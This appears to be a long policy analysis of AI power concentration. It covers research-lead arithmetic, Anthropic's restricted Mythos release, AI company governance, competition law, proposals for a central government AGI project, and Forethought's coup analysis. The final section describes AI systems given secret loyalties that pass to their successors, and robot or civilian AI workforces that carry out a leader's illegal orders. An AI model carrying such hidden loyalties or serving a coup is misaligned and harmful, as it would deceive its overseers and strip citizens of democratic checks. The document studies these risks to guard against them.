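The standard calculation also treats Microsoft and OpenAI as unconnected and doesn't account for four developers renting from the same cloud. Economists have versions that adjust for shared ownership, but none can include a model the regulator doesn't know about.

### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose companies A and B improve their models at the same pace, and A is three months ahead. A then builds a model that makes AI research ten times faster, and keeps it for its own staff. In the next three months, A makes as much progress as it used to make in thirty. B, still working at the old pace, only reaches the point where A was when it built that model. B is still three months behind on the calendar, but at its current pace it would need thirty months to reach A's new position.

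If the new model then speeds up B's research tenfold, B will need another three months to reach A's present position. The gap equals the lead multiplied by the speed-up, as long as the leader keeps the faster tool to itself until the rival builds its own.

A tenfold speed-up is hard to reach because slow steps limit the overall pace. Suppose AI does nine tenths of the research work ten times faster, but the last tenth, such as waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips, takes as long as before. The whole job then takes 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.19 of the old time, a speed-up of about 5.3, so a three-month lead is worth about 16 months of work at the old pace. If AI speeds up only half of the work, the speed-up is about 1.8 and the lead is worth about five and a half months.

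The public evidence from late 2026 doesn't support a figure near ten. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The laboratory's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to disagree in an interview that The News International reported at the end of November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. Both could be true if AI's help is making up for other methods that now work less well. Outsiders can't check, because the index and the research records belong to Google.

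Anthropic's plans depend on a larger effect. In Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. A prospectus is both a legal and a sales document, so it is better evidence of the company's aims than of its achievements.

The leads that outsiders can measure are short. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best model anyone can download, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. The best downloadable American model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity skills at six to seven months. With so little speed-up, a rival three months behind would reach the leader's current level in about three months, and nobody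 could hold a monopoly for long.

But both comparisons are based on publicly available models, and companies say little about the models they keep internal. Followers also learn a great deal from a leader's releases by testing its products, studying its papers and training their own models on its answers. If the leader stopped releasing its best systems, followers would lose most of that help, and the three-month gap might widen.

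### Restricted release and Project Glasswing

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic built a model, Claude Mythos, that it considered too dangerous to release to the public. Mythos could discover unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them, with little human help. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested it and found that it could also carry out multi-stage attacks. Anthropic gave access to a small set of customers and to members of Project Glasswing, a coalition it set up for defensive work. The members included Apple, AWS, Google and JPMorgan Chase.

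A software flaw is most useful to an attacker before the maker of the software knows about it. A maker that can search its own code with Mythos can find the flaw and send customers a repair before attackers have a comparable tool. Starting with a few very large suppliers, such as Apple and Google, makes sense because so many other organisations run their software, and a repair also protects people who have never heard of Glasswing.

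This protection is temporary. If Epoch AI's estimate of the gap is right, anyone will be able to download a model with similar hacking skills within six or seven months after a closed model with those skills is first released to the public. Anthropic expected defending the world's systems to take years. Restricted release therefore gives the best-connected defenders a head start, but it leaves hospitals and small utilities, which may install fixes late or never, about as exposed as before.

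Anthropic has since turned the restriction into a regular procedure. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), it announced the release of one underlying model under two names. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can buy it. Organisations that do cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

In both cases, Anthropic decided who got access. A bank in the coalition could repair its systems months before a rival that Anthropic had not invited. A foreign government that wanted to check its tax computers needed the goodwill of an American company. No statute set the criteria for access or required Anthropic to explain a refusal. In Bovens's terms, the company could explain its choices, but no forum had the power to judge them and impose consequences.

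Anthropic had no obviously better choice on its own. A public release would have helped attackers, and withholding the model entirely would have left defenders without it. Governments can choose the recipients instead, as the US government did with its "trusted partner" lists in 2026, but that moves the power to officials and doesn't by itself create a right of appeal. Either arrangement could include published criteria and an outside body to hear complaints. These safeguards matter more as models improve, because exclusive access to a very capable system is one way a small group might attempt a coup.

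### Who controls the companies

Shareholders normally elect a company's board of directors, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. But a company can separate voting rights from investment, for example by issuing some shares with votes and others without, and the leading AI developers have used that freedom to give power to people other than their investors.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of shares for after its stock-market listing.

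| Class | Main holders | Voting power | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One vote per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| F | A company run by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of votes on general matters | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

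Anthropic listed on 19 November at $83 a share, a price that valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. The offering was the largest on record, at $81.3 billion (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)), but its buyers received only about 5 percent of the company and no control over it. Even someone who bought every Class A share would have only 49.9 percent of the general vote.

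The trust is meant to keep the company to its public purpose, and its members have no financial stake. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that they don't approve products or set strategy. Their influence comes mainly from choosing directors, and in April 2026 they appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and that the trust looks like a good governance body but not one devoted to AI safety. He expects it to gain control once enough founders have left.

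OpenAI was the best-known test of whether such a structure can restrain a company's executives. On 17 November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, without warning Microsoft. Three of the six directors held senior jobs at OpenAI and three were independent. Almost all the staff then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and four days later Altman was chief executive again. The CMA thought Microsoft might have played an important part in his return, though Microsoft had no seat on the board.

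OpenAI's directors could legally dismiss Altman, but they could not make employees stay or investors keep funding the company. A trust at Anthropic could face the same problem if it opposed the founders over something the staff supported. OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and its non-profit kept the power to appoint the board. Anthropic gave up sales when it withheld Mythos from the public, but this restraint was voluntary and the company could reverse it.

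A public listing adds a different check, because a listed company must publish audited accounts and describe its main risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them. Outsiders know about the $800 billion in computing commitments because of these rules. But the rules cover what matters to investors, which is often not what matters to voters. Mowshowitz found that the filing mentions the danger of human extinction only briefly. He also inferred from it that Anthropic won't slow its frontier work unless the whole industry does. The duty to balance profit against the public interest is weakened by Delaware law, which lets only shareholders with a large enough holding sue to enforce it.

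### Market safeguards

Merger control lets a regulator stop one company from buying another, and the British investigation of Microsoft and OpenAI shows how an AI partnership can fall outside it. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) believed that Microsoft gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019, and Microsoft accepted this. The CMA had not investigated at the time because AI was at an early stage and OpenAI sold nothing in Britain. When it opened a case in December 2023, it was too late to challenge the original deal, and it could act only if Microsoft had since moved from influence to control. After fifteen months it decided that this had not happened, so it had no jurisdiction and never ruled on whether the partnership harmed competition.

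The CMA also cleared Microsoft's hiring from Inflection and the deals Amazon and Google made with Anthropic. Jowitt describes the political pressure around these decisions in *CMA Drops Microsoft’s OpenAI Probe Amid Government Growth Focus*. Ministers had told the CMA to be "less risk averse", and its new chair had once run Amazon's British business. This doesn't prove that anyone interfered with a case, and the legal reasoning in the Microsoft decision is detailed. But when ministers choose a regulator's leaders, the regulator is a weaker check on companies those ministers want to attract.

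American regulators have continued to investigate Microsoft, partly over AI. Fortune (2025) reported that about a third of the questions in one FTC demand to the company concerned its AI business. Bloomberg Government's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026) adds that the agency later sent demands to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors. Cases like this can address abuses of a strong position, but they can do little about a company that just built the best model, because growing large by making a better product is legal and most people would want it to stay legal.

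Fair-access duties would go further by requiring a company that controls something essential, such as cloud capacity or a leading model, to supply it to rivals on reasonable terms. The CMA can impose rules of this kind on companies it designates as having "strategic market status". Its *Cloud services market investigation* recommended in July 2025 that the CMA prioritise cases against Microsoft and AWS. In March 2026 the CMA declined to open them for the time being, which Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations* (2026) calls a surprise.

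The CMA opened a case on Microsoft's business software. In October, its *Proposed decision* (2026) proposed designating the company, with a final decision due by 13 February 2027. The proposal covers five digital activities, and the CMA may do further work on AI features, among other subjects, according to EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026). If the CMA imposes rules on AI in office software, they will come more than four years after ChatGPT's release.

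The main objection to a duty of access is that it conflicts with restricted release. A law that made Anthropic sell Mythos to every competitor on equal terms would defeat the purpose of withholding it. But a company could also cite safety as an excuse to refuse a rival, so an independent body with the technical staff to examine the model would have to judge whether the safety concern was real. Economists also object that companies will invest less in data centres if they expect to have to share them.

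Interoperability, a more modest remedy, means that one supplier's products work with another's, so customers can switch or use several at once. In March 2026 Microsoft and Amazon agreed to make this easier in Britain and to reduce egress fees, which cloud companies charge for moving data out. Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter* (2026) notes that these steps are not legally binding. The European Commission had opened inquiries in November 2025 into whether to bring the same two companies' cloud services under its stricter rules for digital gatekeepers. By October 2026 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) thought the companies could do more, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026), and in November it began collecting further evidence from cloud developers. Easier switching would help a start-up that rents its computing power, but it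 would mostly move customers between the same few large companies and wouldn't reduce the cost of reaching the frontier.

Governments could pay part of that cost by building public computing capacity for universities, small companies and independent testers. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund to build very large AI data centres with private partners. That is about 3 percent of Anthropic's computing commitments alone, so a programme of this size can't produce many rivals to the leading developers. It could pay for researchers to examine models and check companies' claims, which would improve oversight more than building another chatbot would. A government that spent enough to compete at the frontier would own a frontier system itself, which would add to concerns about state power.

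Open-weight models are the most effective market check so far. Anyone with enough hardware can run one without the developer's permission, and the developer cannot withdraw copies from a customer after a dispute. Open models also limit what the leading companies can charge. But nobody can withdraw them from criminals either, and users can train away the safeguards. An open release of Mythos in the spring of 2026 would have given attackers and defenders the same tool on the same day. The supply of open models is also insecure, because it depends on companies, many of them Chinese, continuing to give away models that are very expensive to train.

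### Do licences protect incumbents?

Several people have proposed that companies should need a government licence to build or release the most capable models. Sam Altman suggested a licensing agency to the US Senate in May 2023. Critics replied that the head of a leading company had good reason to want rules that new competitors would find hard to meet. Ferguson made the wider argument in an opinion he later quoted in his statement on the partnerships, warning that a "knee-jerk regulatory response" would further entrench the large technology companies and drive developers abroad.

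Whether a licence would do this depends largely on who needs one. If compliance cost $20 million, a start-up with a budget of $10 million could not pay, while a company planning a $1 billion training run would add 2 percent to its costs. Supporters therefore propose to license only the largest training runs, so that small developers would never have to apply. A company that can afford such a run would not cancel it over an extra 2 percent, so on cost alone the critics' case is weak for the largest runs.

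Their argument about delay is stronger. If a challenger waits six months for a licence while established companies keep selling models that are already licensed, the wait is twice as long as the gap Raschka measured between the best open and closed models. A fixed deadline for decisions would help, as would making the established companies reapply for each new model. Open-weight developers would have a further problem if the licence made them responsible for what strangers did with downloaded copies. A government can also withhold a licence from a company that has refused it something else.

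## Proposals for a single government-led AI project, 2024 to 2025

A government could take charge of building advanced AI itself instead of licensing AI companies. This idea appeared in a manuscript published online in June 2024, then in an official recommendation, and then, in a much weaker form, in a presidential order in November 2025. In most versions, at least part of the project would be classified, meaning that only people with a security clearance and a need to know could lawfully learn about it.

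People in Silicon Valley had talked about a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence for years, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to set one up and secure it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the idea to a much wider audience on 4 June 2024 with a book-length manuscript, *Situational Awareness*. He predicted in its chapter *IV. The Project* that some form of government AGI project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading companies to merge into it more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, and Congress to approve trillions of dollars for chips and power.

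Aschenbrenner thought the AI companies might deal with the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, perhaps through a joint venture with the big cloud providers, so the army wouldn't necessarily employ the researchers. He didn't want the project to repeat the secrecy of the 1940s, and suggested in a footnote that the Senate should confirm its key officials. But he admitted that hardly anyone had figured out how the project's checks and balances would work.

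Aschenbrenner presented this mainly as a forecast. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that such a forecast helps bring about what it predicts, because officials who believe a national race is inevitable will start racing. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) questions the assumptions behind AGI by 2027. In December 2026 the leading companies were still separate, and one of them had just sold shares to the public.

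The proposal gained official backing in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) quotes the commission's call for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission also wanted multi-year contracts for AI and cloud companies, and the highest priority for AI supplies under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president put defence orders ahead of other customers. The commission can only advise Congress, which has not created the programme.

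### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order that called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order put the Department of Energy in charge of a computing platform for science. The platform combines the national laboratories' supercomputers and the government's scientific data with AI models that can propose hypotheses and help run experiments. The order gave the energy secretary 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as nuclear fusion and biotechnology, and 270 days to try to demonstrate the platform on one of them.

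Under the order, companies take part by agreement. Its aims did not include building AGI, merging the AI companies or giving officials new power over them. It provided no money of its own, and Scientific American noted that it set no defined budget and came while federal agencies were making huge cuts to research grants.

Parts of the platform can be secret, since the order requires it to follow classification rules and to vet its users. The energy secretary must report on its progress to the president every year, but the order does not require a report to Congress.

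A year later the mission was under way, but on a modest scale. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reports that about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion and that companies had promised another $2.5 billion, partly as computing time and access to their models. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts 297 projects in the first year. Most of the publicity concerns civilian science, but the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear warheads, also takes part. In June 2026 it announced a flight-test vehicle it had developed with AI under the mission (NNSA, 2026).

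Darío Gil, the director of the Genesis Mission, aims to double scientific productivity within a decade. Clare Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, reports that he rejected claims that his office was diverting other research funds to the mission and said a lack of money was limiting the work. Both houses of Congress had rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would cap Genesis-related work at about $468 million across three offices. In early December the department was running on temporary funding due to expire on the 11th.

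At their peaks, the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4 percent of American economic output, equivalent to about $100 billion a year today, according to figures from Aschenbrenner in The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. The Senate's cap is less than half a percent of that amount. Legislators also knew what the money was for and could refuse it in public, unlike most of their predecessors in the 1940s.

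### The case for one project

Supporters of a central project usually accept what *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the dominance doctrine. It holds that the first country to build a sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over all others, because the AI will speed up both weapons development and further AI research. It also assumes that the country can control the AI. Anyone who rejects either assumption has much less reason to want a central project.

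The most practical argument for a government-led project is security. *America's Superintelligence Project* says that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that companies may be unable to protect their models' weights from a determined foreign state without government help. Aschenbrenner thought the necessary measures would include extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in sealed rooms and limits on researchers' freedom to leave, which few people would accept from an ordinary employer.

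A single project would also end the race between American companies, removing their incentive to cut safety to stay ahead of each other. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its safeguards if a less careful developer was getting ahead. A single project could set one standard for when to stop development and keep to it without pressure from domestic rivals.

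Aschenbrenner's third argument is that if superintelligence is a weapon, it is absurd to leave a chief executive in command of it. He points out that governments don't keep nuclear weapons in check by giving several companies their own arsenals. He also argues that courts, constitutions and officers who refuse illegal orders have been tested over centuries, while the AI companies' special governance structures collapsed the first time they were tested. The OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman supports his claim about the companies. But the older institutions can only restrain a project they know about, so the argument is much weaker if the project is secret from most of them.

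### The mathematics of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known formal argument for having fewer developers. It models a race in which teams cut safety to win. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s*. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

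A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. A high *µ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Beating a rival of equal safety is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*µ*. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

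*s* = *µ* / (*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

In the formula, adding teams makes the race more dangerous. Each team is less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by cutting safety, while the gain from cutting it stays the same.

Information can also raise the danger, which surprised the researchers. With *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
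|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to stay in contention. If all capabilities are public, the leader can see exactly how close the second team is, and the leader's safety level falls to its lead divided by *e*. When *e* = 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3 and a 70 percent chance of disaster.

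The table supports secrecy less strongly than it first appears to, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams should sometimes keep what they know secret. In the safest row, teams do not know their own capability, which is hardly possible for a project that tests its models. Hiding results from rivals therefore moves teams only from the bottom row to the middle one, which lowers the risk from 42 to 33 percent with two teams and barely changes it with five. The model also concerns secrecy between competitors, so it gives no reason to hide results from a cleared committee of legislators.

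Reducing the number of teams may lower the risk of disaster only slightly if it also raises enmity. In a hypothetical race, five teams know one another's capabilities, enmity is 0.5 and *µ* is still 2. If they merge into two national projects, and this turns a commercial contest into a military one and raises enmity to 1, the risk drops only from 45 to 42 percent. More teams can even make the race safer when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

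In this very simple model, every team is equally hostile to every other, so two Californian companies are as hostile to each other as either is to a Chinese one. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can interfere with the trust an agreement would need.

### The case against

Katzke and Futerman argue that the dominance doctrine, which is used to justify a race, gives reasons to avoid one. If superintelligence would give the United States a decisive military advantage, and if states put their own survival first, China would have a strong motive to stop an American project through sabotage or even war. Even if the United States won the race, the builders might lose control of the system or use it to seize power at home. Rendall and colleagues add that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and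 colleagues use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could instead lead countries to a moratorium.

These arguments are about racing China, and someone could accept them and still want a single cautious project at home. Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought considered that option in a late 2024 essay on whether there should be just one Western AGI project. She thought the effects on racing and security were unclear. A merger would stop Western companies racing one another but might prompt China to speed up, and a single project would have fewer points of entry to guard but would attract more determined spies. She was more confident that a merger would concentrate power, because it would remove the rival developers who could check one another. Mainly for that reason, she judged that centralising would probably be a mistake. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also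 favours spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and giving many parties access to frontier AI.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose deterrence as an alternative to a race for dominance. They accept that a state with sole possession of superintelligence could be overwhelmingly strong, so they expect rivals to sabotage any project that comes close, first through spying and cyberattacks and, if those fail, by attacking data centres. In this view, a giant central project would mostly be a target for sabotage. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it could keep all sides from seeking dominance.

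Nuclear deterrence works partly because everyone can tell when a missile has landed. It's much harder to tell when a training run has become threatening, and a country that guesses wrong may attack a harmless data centre or wait too long. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a critic whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argued that the scheme needs changes before it meets the conditions for deterrence. The scheme also has a drawback for democratic oversight, because the president and the intelligence agencies would decide in secret whether to sabotage a foreign data centre.

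Deterrence and treaties both fail if rivals can't see what the other is doing, while a race for dominance rewards secrecy. A government that builds a deeply classified project therefore makes it harder to switch to deterrence or a treaty later.

### Control without ownership

A government could get much of what it wants from a central project without buying any companies. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke called this "soft nationalisation" in a 2024 report. Shareholders keep their companies, but officials steer the companies' work through contracts, security clearances and regulation.

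Suppose a developer earns a fifth of its revenue from defence work. The defence contracts can specify what its models must do and who else may use them. Officials decide which of its engineers receive security clearances, and so who can work on the most sensitive systems. Export rules can limit its foreign customers. No single measure is a takeover, but together they may leave the company's managers with few important decisions to make.

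The Defense Production Act could make this control much tighter. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that it lets the government control the distribution of essential supplies and compel companies to accept certain defence contracts. If officials gave one project first claim on nearly all advanced chips, nobody else could train a frontier model, even without a law against it. She adds that lawyers dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

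*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues for a lighter approach than government ownership. Armies depend on electricity, steel and computers, yet the American government mostly buys them like any other customer. The paper argues that owning AI development would be expensive and that the government doesn't need to own it to keep secrets or stay ahead. Aschenbrenner's comparison with Boeing suggests a similar arrangement, so the two camps differ less in practice than the phrase "Manhattan Project" implies.

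Soft nationalisation has one important advantage over a merger, which is that several companies survive, with different owners and with staff who can refuse an order or resign. But it is harder for a legislature to see. To buy the leading AI companies, a president would need a statute and a very large appropriation, and Congress would debate both. Contract clauses and clearance decisions need no vote, and a company that depends on government business has a good reason not to challenge them in court.

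### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts in AI safety and governance and proposed seven features that would make a central project less dangerous. She takes no position on whether such a project is wise. She doesn't say how many experts she interviewed or how far they agreed, so her list is more useful as a set of designs with precedents than as evidence of what experts think. A central project could go wrong because its technology fails, because its leaders abuse their power, or because they withhold information from the legislature. Most of her features address technical failure, and she says that concentration of power is outside her scope.

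**Information escalation** is mainly a defence against technical failure. Engineers would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a dangerous ability from a set list. Urgent warnings would travel through something like CRITIC, a government alert system from 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. It already runs on a classified network, so the project's secrecy would not prevent the use of such a system.

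The same feature includes a channel for dissent, which could also expose abuse of command. An engineer could object anonymously through a representative, and a panel from outside her chain of command would have to resolve the dispute. This part is more fragile because whistleblower law may not protect people who use such channels. Contractors who report a safety problem may also have to show a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard when a model has not yet caused harm. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure makes a catastrophe less likely. But in a classified project, an engineer who lost before the panel could not take her case to the press.

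**Pause protocols** would let any engineer stop a training run, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line. The engineer would call a designated person who has no contact with the model, so that it can't manipulate them. More senior staff would have to approve a longer pause. Before training resumed, or before the project began using a new model for its own research, the engineers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. These protocols address technical failure and would work in a secret project, but outsiders would not know if leaders had lowered the standard to avoid a delay.

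The plan for automated research limits how much of the project's research is handed over to AI. If AI made research 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it, so Hastings-Woodhouse wants a hard limit on the speed-up. This limit also protects against technical failure. A secret project could adopt it, but Congress would need an inspector with access to the research records to know whether the project obeyed it.

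The geopolitics division would track foreign progress and stay separate from the people building the AI, who might exaggerate the threat to justify going faster. Several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had made their work less cautious. The division would also plan for crises, including stolen weights and an attempted coup inside the project. Classification suits this work, but it means legislators would have to trust an executive agency's account of how close the race was.

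**The verification project** would develop ways to check whether countries were obeying an agreement to limit AI, such as chips that won't run without a valid licence or chips that can't join a large cluster. Verification would make it easier to slow AI development before a technical failure, but it would do nothing about abuse of power at home. It is the feature most likely to survive classification, because Hastings-Woodhouse would put it in a national laboratory outside the core project, with looser security rules. Foreign governments would have to understand the methods to trust them. In 1988, while their countries were still rivals, American and Soviet scientists jointly tested ways to monitor each other's nuclear explosions.

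The proposed board is the strongest check within the project. An act of Congress would give a civilian panel of technical experts the power to approve or forbid the largest training runs and the riskiest internal uses. Decisions that might be irreversible would require a supermajority. The physicists who advised on the use of the atomic bomb in 1945 had no such power. The proposal also draws on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five Senate-confirmed members, no more than three of them from one party. The Energy Department must respond to that board's recommendations but can reject them.

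The proposed board would mostly prevent technical failure, because its remit excludes strategic questions. It could forbid an unsafe training run but not the use of a safe model against the president's opponents. Its legal powers and members' names could be public even if its hearings were secret. Its independence is less certain, because in June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Hastings-Woodhouse treats as the board's closest existing parallel.

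**Audit and risk monitoring** is the only feature that would keep Congress regularly informed about the project. One team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage. A separate audit team, perhaps under a special inspector general like the one who investigated reconstruction spending in Afghanistan, would check whether the safety rules worked and whether staff followed them, so it could detect both technical failures and some abuses of command. If the project were a defence contract, existing law would require reports to Congress twice a year, with public versions that leave out dangerous details.

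Auditors with clearances and the right expertise can do this work in a classified programme, but their position depends on the officials they examine. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Defense Department's inspector general and more than a dozen others. The defence secretary can also stop an audit on national-security grounds. He must give Congress his reasons, but Congress might receive nothing else about the most sensitive part of an AI project.

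## The 2025 analysis of how a small group could seize power with AI

Rulers have always needed soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people can refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could free a ruler from this need. The people in charge of the technology might use it against everyone else, a danger that Hastings-Woodhouse had left out of her plan for a central project.

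The 2025 analysis gives an example of refusal from October 1973, when President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy. The third official in line carried out the order, but the resignations turned the dismissal into a national scandal, and Nixon left office within ten months. An obedient AI system would have written the dismissal letter at once, so there would have been no resignations for newspapers to report.

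The report is about AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers, well beyond any system that existed when the report was published. Forethought estimates that by 2030 one AI project could have AI systems doing the work of 5 million to 50 billion people. It first estimated how many copies of a human-level system a company could afford to run, then multiplied by almost five because a machine can work all 8,760 hours in a year and an American employee works about 1,800. The estimate is very rough, since the top of the range is ten thousand times the bottom. Even 5 million is a quarter of the number of people who work in research and development worldwide.

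In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP, Davidson distinguishes two kinds of coup. In a military coup, officers take over suddenly by force or the threat of it. In an executive coup, an elected leader removes the checks on his power one at a time, as happened in Venezuela, and people may disagree about when democracy ended. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but hardly any in mature democracies. Executive coups are rare there too, though Davidson thinks these countries look much less safe from them than they used to. He and his colleagues claim that AI could make both kinds much easier, for three reasons.

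### AI workforces loyal to one leader

First, a leader could replace people who might refuse his orders with AI systems that obey only him. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army buys robot soldiers while tension with a rival is rising. The head of state insists that, as commander-in-chief, he must be obeyed by the robots. The developers train them to follow both the law and his orders, but the buyers are in a rush and nobody settles which comes first. In a crisis, some of the robots then carry out an illegal order.

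Davidson told AXRP that it might be legal today to program robot soldiers to follow the American president. Human soldiers in the United States are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be too, so a president would find it very hard to get their help with a coup. Replacing them with robots would reopen the question of whether the military's loyalty is to the president or the Constitution, which American military culture settled long ago.

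Obedient AI would also matter in civilian offices. Many governments have legal powers that they rarely use because enforcement takes too many people. With cheap AI labour, a leader could use these powers in full against his opponents. He would also have fewer employees who might stall or talk to a journalist. Forethought is especially worried about bodies meant to check the executive, such as electoral commissions.

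Emergency powers raise this risk most directly. In a war, a pandemic or political unrest, a head of state could use them to deploy AI with little scrutiny from the legislature. Congress would find the emergency hard to end, and by the time it ended, the staff replaced by AI would have found other jobs. Secrecy increases the risk if the rules that govern the systems are classified, because legislators can't tell whose orders take priority. If one company supplies all of an army's robots, a bad rule about whose orders take priority applies to every one of them.

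### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve one person or group against its stated purpose. Forethought compares such a system to a human spy, who seems to work for an institution while serving someone else. A foreign government or a senior official might plant a secret loyalty, but Forethought thinks an executive at a leading AI company is the most likely to do so.

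In 2025, giving an AI system a secret loyalty without being noticed would have been very difficult, because it took a lot of technical work and the resulting deception was crude. The researchers expect both obstacles to shrink. If AI systems take over most of the work of building their successors, an executive will need fewer human accomplices, and fewer people will be around to notice. A compromised system could then help pass its loyalty on to the next generation, and a ministry or an army might end up using a later one.

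This argument depends on people no longer closely supervising AI development, and on detection falling behind. Forethought accepts that detection will improve too, but worries that auditors will have weaker AI than the company they audit, or that the company will refuse them access on grounds of safety, national security or commercial confidentiality. A government in an emergency may also be tempted to cut testing short. A classified central project would be the hardest case, because only the project itself would have the skills to examine its systems, and it would probably use its own AI, which might share the hidden loyalty. If several developers were about equally capable, each could check the others' work.

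### Capabilities that nobody else has

The third reason is exclusive access. A handful of people might control AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, weapons research or hacking. This could result from rising costs that drive out competitors, a merger of the leading companies under government control, or automated research, which multiplies the value of even a short lead. The leaders of the winning organisation could then restrict the best systems to themselves, citing security.

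Exclusive access makes the other two dangers worse, because superior AI would help an executive hide a loyalty or help a president judge which obedient systems he could safely deploy. In the scenario closest to this report's subject, a head of state centralises all frontier development on national-security grounds and keeps the best systems for himself. They help him win elections, watch the population and prosecute opponents selectively. With their help, he then stages a crisis to justify emergency powers, and finally he dissolves the legislature.

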